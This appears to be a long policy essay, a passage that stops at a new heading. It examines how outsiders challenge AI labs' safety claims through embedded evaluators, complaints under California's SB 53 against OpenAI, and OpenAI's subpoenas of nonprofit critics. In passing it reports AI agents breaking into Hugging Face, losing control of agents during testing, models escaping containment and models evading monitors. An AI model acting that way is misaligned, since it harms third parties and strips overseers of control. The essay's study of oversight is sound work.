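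In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced models. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. These terms are from Anthropic's post, as quoted in Ukrainian in Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

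OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. The details vary by assessor. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's conditions, and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out Transluce's.

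| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks, starting in early December |
| What the company can redact | Narrow categories defined in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
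| Other limits on publication | Can't reveal redacted material when criticizing a redaction | Can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Can explain how restrictions affected its conclusions | Can comment on redactions | Yes | Yes |

Unlike the bounties, some of these assessments start from safety claims. Apollo will test four such claims, including that OpenAI's models have not tried to undermine their controls during internal use and that OpenAI's training did not encourage them to. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior. METR will look for misbehavior that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within the run, but OpenAI chose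 which run it would examine.

Goodfire's assignment is closer to consulting. Its specialists will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

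### What METR could find and what it could print

METR's work at Anthropic is the best evidence so far of what a selected assessor can do. On November 5, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research, the level at which the lab starts to treat that capability as a possible danger. The bounties don't provide for this kind of public challenge to a lab's reading of its own threshold.

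METR could make this challenge because Anthropic had shown it a private version of the risk report and extensive unpublished data. METR explains that, for an earlier review of Anthropic's February report, it had also seen a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. By May it had updated its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report (METR 2026). An ordinary outsider would have had to guess at most of this evidence, and Anthropic might have had to read many such guesses to find one as well founded as METR's challenge.

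Readers outside the company still have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. For both November reports, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. The October agreement limits redactions to narrower categories, which should allow METR to publish more, though these still cover technical details that its conclusions may depend on.

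OpenAI's restrictions could matter more. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about that model. Apollo warns that some of the most severe risks arise while companies use models internally, long before release. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can press the company to act, but customers and other researchers won't know whether the unpublished findings contradict OpenAI's published claims.

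Access to employees is another weak point. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access", but Transluce says it doesn't have this. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company hasn't approved in advance. An employee who doubts a safety claim might reasonably keep quiet under that rule. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

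### The price of being chosen

Assessors chosen by a lab raise very few frivolous challenges, because they know the subject, have seen the evidence, and have reputations that depend on being right. But the lab also decides what they examine and whether they come back. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

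METR's disagreement over the threshold is some evidence against this view, since an evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would have left it out. But it is only one case, and METR agreed with the company on the more important question of how high the risk was. A harder test would be a finding that required a lab to delay a profitable model.

Refusing payment solves only part of the problem. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. But Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 for a longer assessment with broader access. OpenAI also approves the individual staff members and decides on each request for more access during the pilot. Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals, which gives OpenAI a reason to limit its refusals and helps readers judge how far to trust the result.

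Brundage and colleagues propose stronger safeguards. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships with companies, and people moving between auditing and the industry in either direction would have to observe a cooling-off period. Standard terms would stop a company from shopping around for a favorable auditor, which is a danger even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each auditor has a 20% chance of missing a serious problem, independently of the others. A company that privately consulted three and published only the most favorable report would have a 49% chance of finding at least one who had missed it.

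They also want a nonprofit body, with standards approved by the government, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. These proposals would move some of the choice away from the lab. Several of the paper's co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would have to follow such rules. Their involvement is a good sign that the rules are workable, but it doesn't prove that they are strict enough.

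An embedded assessor could also help people the lab would never invite. If the graduate student could send her refusal test to Transluce while its staff were working at OpenAI, they might be able to check the model version and answer her within a day, without showing her anything confidential. Transluce's published terms don't give it this job. A small team there for six weeks couldn't read hundreds of such messages either, so it would need a filter of its own, perhaps a short form that asks which published claim is wrong and what evidence would settle the matter.

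## A free complaint to a regulator: the Midas Project and OpenAI

A researcher whom no lab has invited, and whose challenge fits none of the bounty forms, can still take it to the government for free. California's SB 53 makes a lab's own safety framework legally binding, so she can accuse the lab of breaking it. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog group, accused OpenAI of this in February 2026 and again in September. Both challenges had a reasonable basis, but the state hasn't publicly ruled on either.

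### What SB 53 gives an outsider

Most of SB 53's duties fall on companies that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires each company's framework to cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model could be catastrophically dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it manages the risks of models it uses only internally. The company chooses the thresholds and safeguards and can change them at any time, as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

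With each new model, the company must also publish summaries of its risk assessments under the framework, their results, and any other steps it took to follow the framework. It can include these in the model's system card.

SB 53 prohibits a company from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework. The company has a defense if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances, but this defense covers only statements. Suppose a lab promises in its framework to test whether each model can help someone make bioweapons, skips one test through a clerical error, and announces that it followed the framework. The announcement might be excusable, but the lab could still owe a penalty for the missing test.

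The penalty depends on how severe the violation is. Amendments to the bill cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith defense, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, and the law doesn't require him to respond to an outsider's complaint.

The public reporting channel at the Office of Emergency Services doesn't help her much either. It takes reports of "critical safety incidents", and three of the four kinds require actual harm, such as a death or injury after a lab loses control of a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A missing safeguard or an unpublished risk rating fits none of these. Even when an incident qualifies, the office "shall review" reports from developers but only "may review" reports from the public.

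SB 53 does more for employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents.

| | Outsider | Employee who works on these risks |
|---|---|---|
| Legal right to a reply | None | Monthly updates from a large lab on a report made through its anonymous internal channel |
| Right to sue under SB 53 | None | Yes, if the lab retaliates for a protected report or tries to prevent one |
| Legal fees | None | A court may award reasonable attorney's fees if the employee wins |
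| Penalty in SB 53 for being wrong | None | None |

The fee award is one-way, since SB 53 has no matching award for a lab that wins. It pays for a lawyer in a retaliation case and isn't a bounty for exposing a false safety claim. The employee has to show that her report probably contributed to the lab's action against her. The lab then has to prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way without the report. A judge considering a temporary order must also take into account the chilling effect on other employees.

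To be protected, the employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that her report reveals a violation or a serious danger, but she doesn't have to be right. This standard protects honest mistakes and is close to the line that separates them from frivolous challenges. The amendments removed contractors from this part of the law, so it doesn't protect them.

### February: whether a "High" rating required more safeguards

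OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which defines dangerous capabilities and the precautions they call for. For "large-scale internal deployment" of a model at that level, the framework requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment". A misaligned model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, for instance by hiding its abilities or sabotaging their research. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards.

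OpenAI replied that the framework required the safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without a person directing it. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. OpenAI had meant to require the safeguards when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it believed this model lacked.

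The framework uses the words "in conjunction with" in the column that describes the risk, where OpenAI explains that a skilled hacking model with long-range autonomy could get around the company's own controls. The next column lists the safeguards, and its line about misalignment doesn't make long-range autonomy a condition. The Midas Project's reading fits the wording better, although OpenAI's fits the purpose of the rule, because a model that can't act alone for long is less able to carry out a campaign of sabotage.

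A second passage could support either side. In a separate table, OpenAI lists a "potential response" to long-range autonomy: requiring a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any category. The entry may apply only to models with long-range autonomy, since that is its subject, but the only condition it states is the High or Critical rating.

The Midas Project's interpretation of the rule predates its complaint. In April 2025, ten months earlier, a LessWrong post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had summarized the rule the same way, though it added the word "probably". Nolan reported that Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, wrote on X that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

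OpenAI hardly disputed that the safeguards were missing. It had been monitoring its staff's use of the model but reviewed that activity only afterwards. It acknowledged in the system card that this couldn't prevent harm well enough to meet the framework's standard for internal deployment. So the dispute was mainly about what the clause meant and, if OpenAI's reading was right, whether the model lacked long-range autonomy.

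The evidence about autonomy was mixed. OpenAI had no robust test for it and relied on substitutes and the judgment of its internal safety group. Results from OpenAI's own simulated network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and a U.S. government testing center found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of work. But the model failed every challenge in an outside security firm's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

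OpenAI also handled its uncertainty in two different ways. It assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it couldn't rule that out, but it assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it. An impartial reviewer could fairly have asked why OpenAI was cautious about only one of these capabilities.

The Midas Project's case also has a legal problem. SB 53 penalizes a company for breaking the framework it publishes under that law, and it isn't clear that the Preparedness Framework was that document in February. Nolan described its commitments as legally binding at the time, but by July, Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, called the framework voluntary. OpenAI published a different document as its California framework in May. If the Preparedness Framework wasn't OpenAI's SB 53 framework in February,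 OpenAI could have broken it without violating the law's duty to follow a published framework.

The February challenge was not frivolous, because a plain reading of a published rule supported it and most of the facts came from OpenAI's own system card. It is harder to say whether the challenge was valid, because a reviewer might well have accepted the Midas Project's reading of the clause and still found no violation of SB 53.

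The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, pointed out that the models involved had operated on their own for days, so OpenAI could no longer use a lack of long-range autonomy as a reason to omit the safeguards. This was a good challenge regarding those models, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier and weaker model, could have done the same. Johnston also thought the models had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level, but he volunteered that the definition left room for dispute, since it requires a model to find exploits "of all severity levels".

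### September: the missing risk tiers

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May. In it, the company states that "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework" for the purposes of SB 53, which removes the legal doubt that affected the February challenge. The framework covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation, such as election interference; and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. For most of these, OpenAI defines three tiers, with Tier 3 the most dangerous.

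The Midas Project checked the next three releases: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the system cards gave a tier in any category, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The group counted this as at least three violations. It was especially concerned about loss of control, the risk that the summer's incidents had brought to public attention.

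OpenAI replied that it was confident in its compliance and that it shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. Much as it had in May, it called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said the May document explains how its practices align with legal requirements. This doesn't answer the accusation, because the May document is the one SB 53 requires the company to follow.

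OpenAI has a better answer in the May framework's wording. It wrote, "We estimate systemic risks where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers", which leaves the company a lot of discretion. It also promised to "publish details of these assessments in system cards" or in other reports at launch, but the framework contains no express promise to publish a tier. OpenAI could argue that it assigned tiers internally and published enough detail without them.

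The Midas Project can cite two other passages in reply. OpenAI wrote, without the qualification, that when it decides whether to accept a risk, "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". SB 53 requires OpenAI to publish a summary of the results of its assessments under the framework. If an assessment results in a tier, a summary that omits the tier is arguably incomplete.

The omission matters more for some categories than for others, because OpenAI did rate these models under its Preparedness Framework, and some of those ratings use almost the same definitions.

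| Category | Tiers in the May framework | Closest rating in the Preparedness Framework | What readers lose without the tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Three | High closely matches Tier 2, and Critical matches Tier 3 | Little beyond the label |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three | High and Critical match Tiers 2 and 3 for chemical and biological threats | Little for those threats |
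| Harmful manipulation | None defined | None | Nothing, because there is no tier to report |
| Loss of control | Three, partly "exploratory" | Self-improvement only | Most of the rating |

When OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, anyone with both documents could work out that it belonged in Tier 3, so withholding the label probably misled nobody. OpenAI never defined a tier for harmful manipulation, so it had none to leave out.

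The allegation is much stronger for loss of control. OpenAI wrote in the May framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of this risk. The tiers depend partly on whether a model can evade the people and software monitoring it, and the Preparedness Framework has no rating for that. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* contains some relevant evidence, including a finding that Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take unauthorized or destructive actions. But a model can misbehave less often than its predecessor and still be better at escaping detection, so a reader can't tell from the comparison which tier Astra belongs in.

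A careful reviewer would probably have dismissed the part about harmful manipulation, treated the cyber and weapons labels as minor, and asked OpenAI to explain what it had concluded about loss of control. A complaint can overreach in some places and still have a reasonable basis. If the state penalized challengers for every weak point, the Midas Project would have had a reason to make only its safest argument, or perhaps not to complain.

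### What the attorney general did

In February, the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but couldn't comment on investigations, even to confirm or deny that one existed. Nolan doesn't report whether the Midas Project had sent its allegation to the state or only published it, but the office knew of the allegation because Nolan had asked about it.

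The state acted more visibly after the Hugging Face break-in. By the end of September, Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) also says the office is monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws more broadly. That monitoring could include the Midas Project's allegations, but the announcement doesn't commit the office to deciding them.

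On November 16, Bonta sued OpenAI. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (Scripps News, 2026) describes the suit as partly about deceptive safety claims, so the state was itself challenging safety claims in court.

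The first page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists two laws, neither of which is SB 53. One is the state's unfair competition law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. The other lets public officials seek an end to a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community at large. A plaintiff can base an unfair competition claim on a breach of another law, so an argument based on SB 53 is still possible.

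The complaint opens with the July attack and the experimental models behind it. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately left protections off these models while assuring the public that it tested them under strict control. Its accusation that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" resembles the Midas Project's. But the opening pages don't mention the Midas Project, GPT-5.3-Codex or the missing tiers. They do use information from other outsiders. Hugging Face told OpenAI about the attack, and third parties helped identify similar ones. The pages also cite warnings from current and former employees about an irreversible loss of control.

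Bonta could also get evidence that no watchdog could. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Even so, he accuses the company of stonewalling by answering his subpoenas largely with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true. A win for the state wouldn't prove the Midas Project right, because OpenAI could have run a dangerous test in July without having been required to apply extra safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex in February or to publish a risk tier for Astra.

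Bonta may have preferred the older laws because the complaint can also ask the court to order changes, whereas under SB 53 he could seek at most $1 million per violation. If each of the three releases without tiers were one violation, the maximum would be $3 million, or 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company the framework rules cover. An office with limited staff has little reason to spend months on such a case unless it wants to set a precedent. SB 53 also has gaps in its coverage of testing before release. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to extend the law to monitoring during development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

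### Free to file and easy to ignore

Complaining to the attorney general requires no deposit, and SB 53 sets no penalty for a complaint that turns out to be wrong. Preparing a complaint can also cost little, as it did for the Midas Project, which mostly had to compare OpenAI's documents with each other. A small group with no laboratory and no paying client could therefore bring two serious challenges in a year. The group still faced some risk, because OpenAI had already subpoenaed it in a separate lawsuit, but that risk didn't come from the complaint system.

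The state protects itself from baseless complaints by keeping the right to ignore them. Someone may have to skim each one, but nobody has to investigate it or reply. Curl's volunteers had less freedom to do this, and had to examine every report because a missed flaw could hurt millions of users. However, the attorney general can ignore a strong complaint as easily as a baseless one.

In the filing-threshold model, this discretion works like OpenAI's freedom to decide which reports qualify for its bounty, but it can deter people even more. Suppose a researcher is 90% sure that her complaint is valid, and it takes $900 worth of her time. If the regulator always ruled, she would need to value success at more than $1,000 to file. If it rules on only one complaint in ten, her chance of a favorable ruling drops to 9%, so she needs to value success at more than $10,000.

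A regulator's silence doesn't deter a rival company that files only for press coverage. The company may prefer no ruling, because then no official will call its complaint baseless. A watchdog group also benefits from coverage, and creating public pressure may be a good reason for it to file. But newspapers will tend to cover weak and strong allegations the same way, quoting each side.

The attorney general's silence hurts labs too. OpenAI has said twice that it is confident in its compliance, but it has no decision to show anyone who doubts it. The attorney general has a reasonable motive for staying silent, since confirming an investigation could damage a company before anyone has established wrongdoing, but that motive is weaker once an inquiry is over.

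Nobody outside the government can tell how well the filter works. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized annual reports on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for reports from employees. Neither has to count outsiders' complaints about a lab's framework, so there will be no confirmed rate like curl's to show whether free filing has attracted many frivolous complaints or only a few careful ones.

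SB 53 also gives labs a reason to write vague frameworks. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri et al., 2025) argues that the earlier document doesn't commit OpenAI to any particular practice. But that document contained the word "require", which gave the Midas Project something definite to point to in February. By September, the group was relying on a document that promised tiers "where appropriate and practicable". Vague wording makes it harder to show that a lab broke a promise, so more of the challenges against it will look weak. A reviewer could counter this by interpreting unclear wording against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with contracts, but SB 53 doesn't require this.

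Candid labs are also easier to challenge. The Midas Project's best evidence in February was OpenAI's own admission about its monitoring. KQED noted in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to have publicly disclosed that models had escaped containment. Other developers may have had escapes they didn't disclose. If outsiders can cite only what a company publishes, a secretive company will face fewer well-founded complaints.

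A modest reform would be for California to require a lab to reply in writing within, say, 30 days to any complaint that names the model, quotes the clause of the framework, and identifies what is missing, even if the state doesn't rule on the complaint. European privacy law similarly entitles people to learn what happened to their complaints. Both of the Midas Project's allegations would qualify. The retired teacher who took a chatbot's "confession" as proof of a cover-up would not qualify, because he has no clause to quote. In September, OpenAI could have settled much of the dispute with a paragraph giving its tier for loss of control or explaining why it had none. People could use a chatbot to produce complaints in the right format, so the state might also need to let labs answer duplicates together.

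### Who can start a review elsewhere

Governor Gavin Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, both due to take effect at the start of 2027. Under New York's RAISE Act, large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, as The Paypers explains in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In New York, as in California, the lab's own report is the obvious place to start when reviewing an incident.

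From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could check whether a lab had assigned its promised risk tiers, even if the lab hadn't disclosed that they were missing and no watchdog had noticed. A complaint might still help the auditor decide where to look.

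*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major bills that Congress was considering in early December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, so officials could start a review without waiting for a complaint. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so each release would prompt a review. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, where they could see directly what the Midas Project had to infer. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That could give a company in Hugging Face's position grounds to sue, but it wouldn't help a researcher who has suffered no harm.

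## When the company pursues its critics: subpoenas and anti-SLAPP laws

The Midas Project could complain to California's attorney general for free, but it had already found that criticizing OpenAI can be expensive. In 2025, during a lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, including The Midas Project. Most of the criticism concerned OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit company, not a published safety claim. But a lab could also subpoena or sue someone who disputes a safety claim.

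### Nine requests to a group with three employees

Musk co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, xAI. He sued OpenAI over its restructuring, and in April 2025 it filed counterclaims accusing him of a "relentless" campaign that included press attacks, "harassing legal claims" and "a sham bid for OpenAI's assets" (OpenAI, 2025). In August 2025, a judge ruled that Musk had to face these accusations, according to NDTV's *Musk's lawyers ask US judge to block OpenAI*.

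The counterclaims gave OpenAI a reason to seek evidence of such a campaign through *discovery*, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side gathers evidence. A party can get evidence from people outside the case with a *subpoena*, a legal order to hand over documents or testify. In federal court, the party's lawyer can issue one without a judge reviewing it first.

In early August, OpenAI served separate subpoenas on Encode, the advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin (Krietzberg, 2025, *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*). Calvin says a sheriff's deputy brought his to the door as he and his wife sat down to dinner. The Midas Project and its founder, Tyler Johnston, also received subpoenas. The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* lists other recipients, including the Future of Life Institute and the San Francisco Foundation.

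OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later published the nine requests to Encode to show what the company was seeking. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, a hostile commentary, reproduces them in full.

| What OpenAI wanted from Encode | Limited to Musk or other named parties? |
|---|---|
| Musk's role in founding Encode | Yes |
| Coordination with Musk, Meta, Mark Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute on anything concerning OpenAI | Yes |
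| Communications with the same parties about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Yes |
| Donations, loans or investments from Musk | Yes |
| All of Encode's funders, with amounts and dates | No |
| All documents about OpenAI's governance or structure | No |
| All documents about SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI | No |
| Musk's involvement in an open letter to OpenAI | Yes |
| All documents about the February 2025 bid for OpenAI, or any other bid | No, but limited to bids |

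The subpoena to The Midas Project also covered all the group's funders and all documents about OpenAI's structure, but didn't mention SB 53. Johnston said complying would in practice have meant listing every journalist, congressional office, partner organization and former employee the group had talked to about the restructuring.

### What OpenAI says it wanted, and what its critics suspect

Kwon said Encode had sided with Musk in court without fully disclosing its funding, so OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was backing it. He called subpoenas routine and said lawyers normally ask for "all" documents and then negotiate. Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI attorney, said the company wanted to know whether the groups' backers held stakes in its competitors, according to *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* in The Decoder. Calvin believes OpenAI used the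 Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics while legislators were still debating SB 53.

The published requests support part of each account. Five of the nine are about Musk and other named parties, as Kwon said. Three others are not limited to those parties, and it is hard to see why looking for Musk's influence required every document Encode had about a state bill.

Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, also disputed that Encode had exposed itself to a subpoena by joining the case. Encode had only filed a friend-of-the-court brief, which he says included information about its funding. The Midas Project and at least two other subpoena recipients hadn't filed one. All of them had campaigned against the restructuring, as had Page, who worked with several of the groups.

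Page's evidence weakens OpenAI's explanation but doesn't prove that the company meant to intimidate anyone. A company that sincerely suspected Musk of secretly funding the campaign might have chosen the same targets. The journalist Timothy Lee suggested another possibility, that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and not supervised them closely.

Kwon's evidence of coordination was also thin. He described the Midas Project as one of several groups that had "suddenly" formed after Musk sued. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands* that Johnston replied that the group was 19 months old and had never taken Musk's money. It would therefore have been founded around March 2024, shortly after Musk's first lawsuit, so Kwon was roughly right about the timing. But many people began worrying about OpenAI's structure around then without Musk's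 help. In the statements Mowshowitz quotes, Kwon cites no document showing that Musk had funded either group.

At least one senior person at OpenAI objected. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* quotes Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, who wrote that "this doesn't seem great" but agreed that Musk was out to get the company.

### A dispute that ended without a ruling

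On August 29, 2025, a magistrate judge temporarily blocked further discovery into Musk's $97.4 billion offer for OpenAI and any involvement by Meta and Zuckerberg (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). Three of the nine requests to Encode concerned some of the same topics, but the ruling didn't decide whether Encode or anyone else had to comply with a subpoena.

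Calvin says that Encode objected in writing, explaining why it would not hand over its private communications, and that OpenAI never replied. Kwon said Calvin's lawyer had denied having some of the material and refused to provide the rest, and that discovery had since closed. So no judge appears to have decided whether OpenAI was entitled to Encode's messages about SB 53. Calvin also says a magistrate judge criticized OpenAI's conduct in discovery more generally. That criticism supports his complaint about OpenAI's methods, but not necessarily his view of its motive.

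### Paying the same whether right or wrong

Kwon is correct that a subpoena doesn't assign fault, but this also means a company can make a critic spend money without showing that she did anything wrong. She has to preserve her files, hire a lawyer, and either search for the documents or object. If the dispute reaches a judge, he considers whether the documents are relevant and the burden is reasonable, but not whether her criticism was frivolous.

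In the filing-threshold model, this risk works like a nonrefundable fee. The careful researcher with a 95% chance of success expects to gain $50 from her challenge. If the challenge also carries a 1% risk of a subpoena that would cost her $30,000 to answer, that risk costs her $300 on average, so she expects to lose $250. Even if she were certain of being right, she would expect to lose $200.

A subpoena also takes up a larger share of a small group's time. Encode had three full-time employees, and the Midas Project had only Johnston. If responding takes 100 hours of staff time, a one-person group stops all its other work for two and a half weeks. A large company can leave the work to its legal department, which can draft one subpoena and send much the same text to six more groups.

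Some harms continue after a subpoena lapses. Johnston said that insurance brokers refused to cover the Midas Project because of news coverage of the subpoena. The insurers may have had other reasons, but a group without liability insurance has more to fear from the next legal threat. Employees who talk to watchdogs also have reason to worry. Calvin says OpenAI asked for his messages with its former employees, so anyone thinking of telling a nonprofit about a false safety claim would have to consider that the company might one day read the message.

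Calvin and Johnston both kept criticizing OpenAI after the subpoenas, and the Midas Project made its two SB 53 allegations the following year. Johnston thought he might have given in if he had been less experienced.

### How California protects a critic who is sued

A *SLAPP*, or strategic lawsuit against public participation, is a suit brought to burden a critic rather than to win. The company can lose in court and still get what it wanted if the critic runs out of money or takes down her report. California's anti-SLAPP law, section 425.16 of its Code of Civil Procedure, is meant to end such suits before they become expensive.

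If a lab sues the graduate student who wrongly claimed that it overstated its refusal rate, she can file a *special motion to strike*, normally within 60 days of receiving the complaint. She has to show that the lab is suing her over speech or petitioning connected with a public issue, which shouldn't be hard for a post about the safety of a widely used AI model.

The lab then has to show that it will probably win, which means having a legally sound claim and enough evidence to support it if a jury believes that evidence. This bar is fairly low, because the judge doesn't weigh one side's evidence against the other's. The lab can prove that the student's statement was false. But a well-known lab would probably count as a public figure on the subject of its own safety record, so for defamation it would also need evidence that she knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. She had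 sincerely misread an incomplete document, so the judge should strike the claim.

Discovery stops when the critic files an anti-SLAPP motion and resumes only if she loses, unless the judge allows specific requests for good cause. So the lab can't demand all her emails while the judge decides whether it has a case.

If the student wins the motion, the lab ordinarily has to pay her lawyer. If she loses, she pays the lab's legal costs for the motion only if the judge finds it frivolous or filed solely to cause delay. If her motion was reasonable but failed, she still has to pay her own lawyer, and the case continues. American civil-rights law favors one side in a similar way.

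Fee awards protect critics better than they deter companies. Suppose a lab sues a student and expects to gain $500,000 by discouraging other critics. If it spends $100,000 on the suit, loses, and pays the student's $60,000 legal bill, it still gains $340,000.

The protection is also weaker in California's federal courts, where judges allow discovery before ruling if the motion disputes the company's facts. In October 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that a critic whose motion fails can no longer appeal immediately (Turner, Laidman and colleagues, 2025, *Ninth Circuit Removes Right to Immediate Appeal*). She may have to go through a whole trial first. The court did not decide whether critics can keep using the law in federal court.

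Labs can use the same law against challengers. If a private plaintiff sues a lab over a published safety claim, the lab can argue that it was speaking on a public issue. The plaintiff would then have to support her case before discovery, while the lab still held most of the evidence. The law has an exception for lawsuits by public prosecutors, so it wouldn't have let OpenAI strike the attorney general's suit. It also has an exception for some sales statements, but a technical report that warns of a model's dangers while reassuring customers isn't obviously a sales statement.

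### X and the researchers who counted hateful posts

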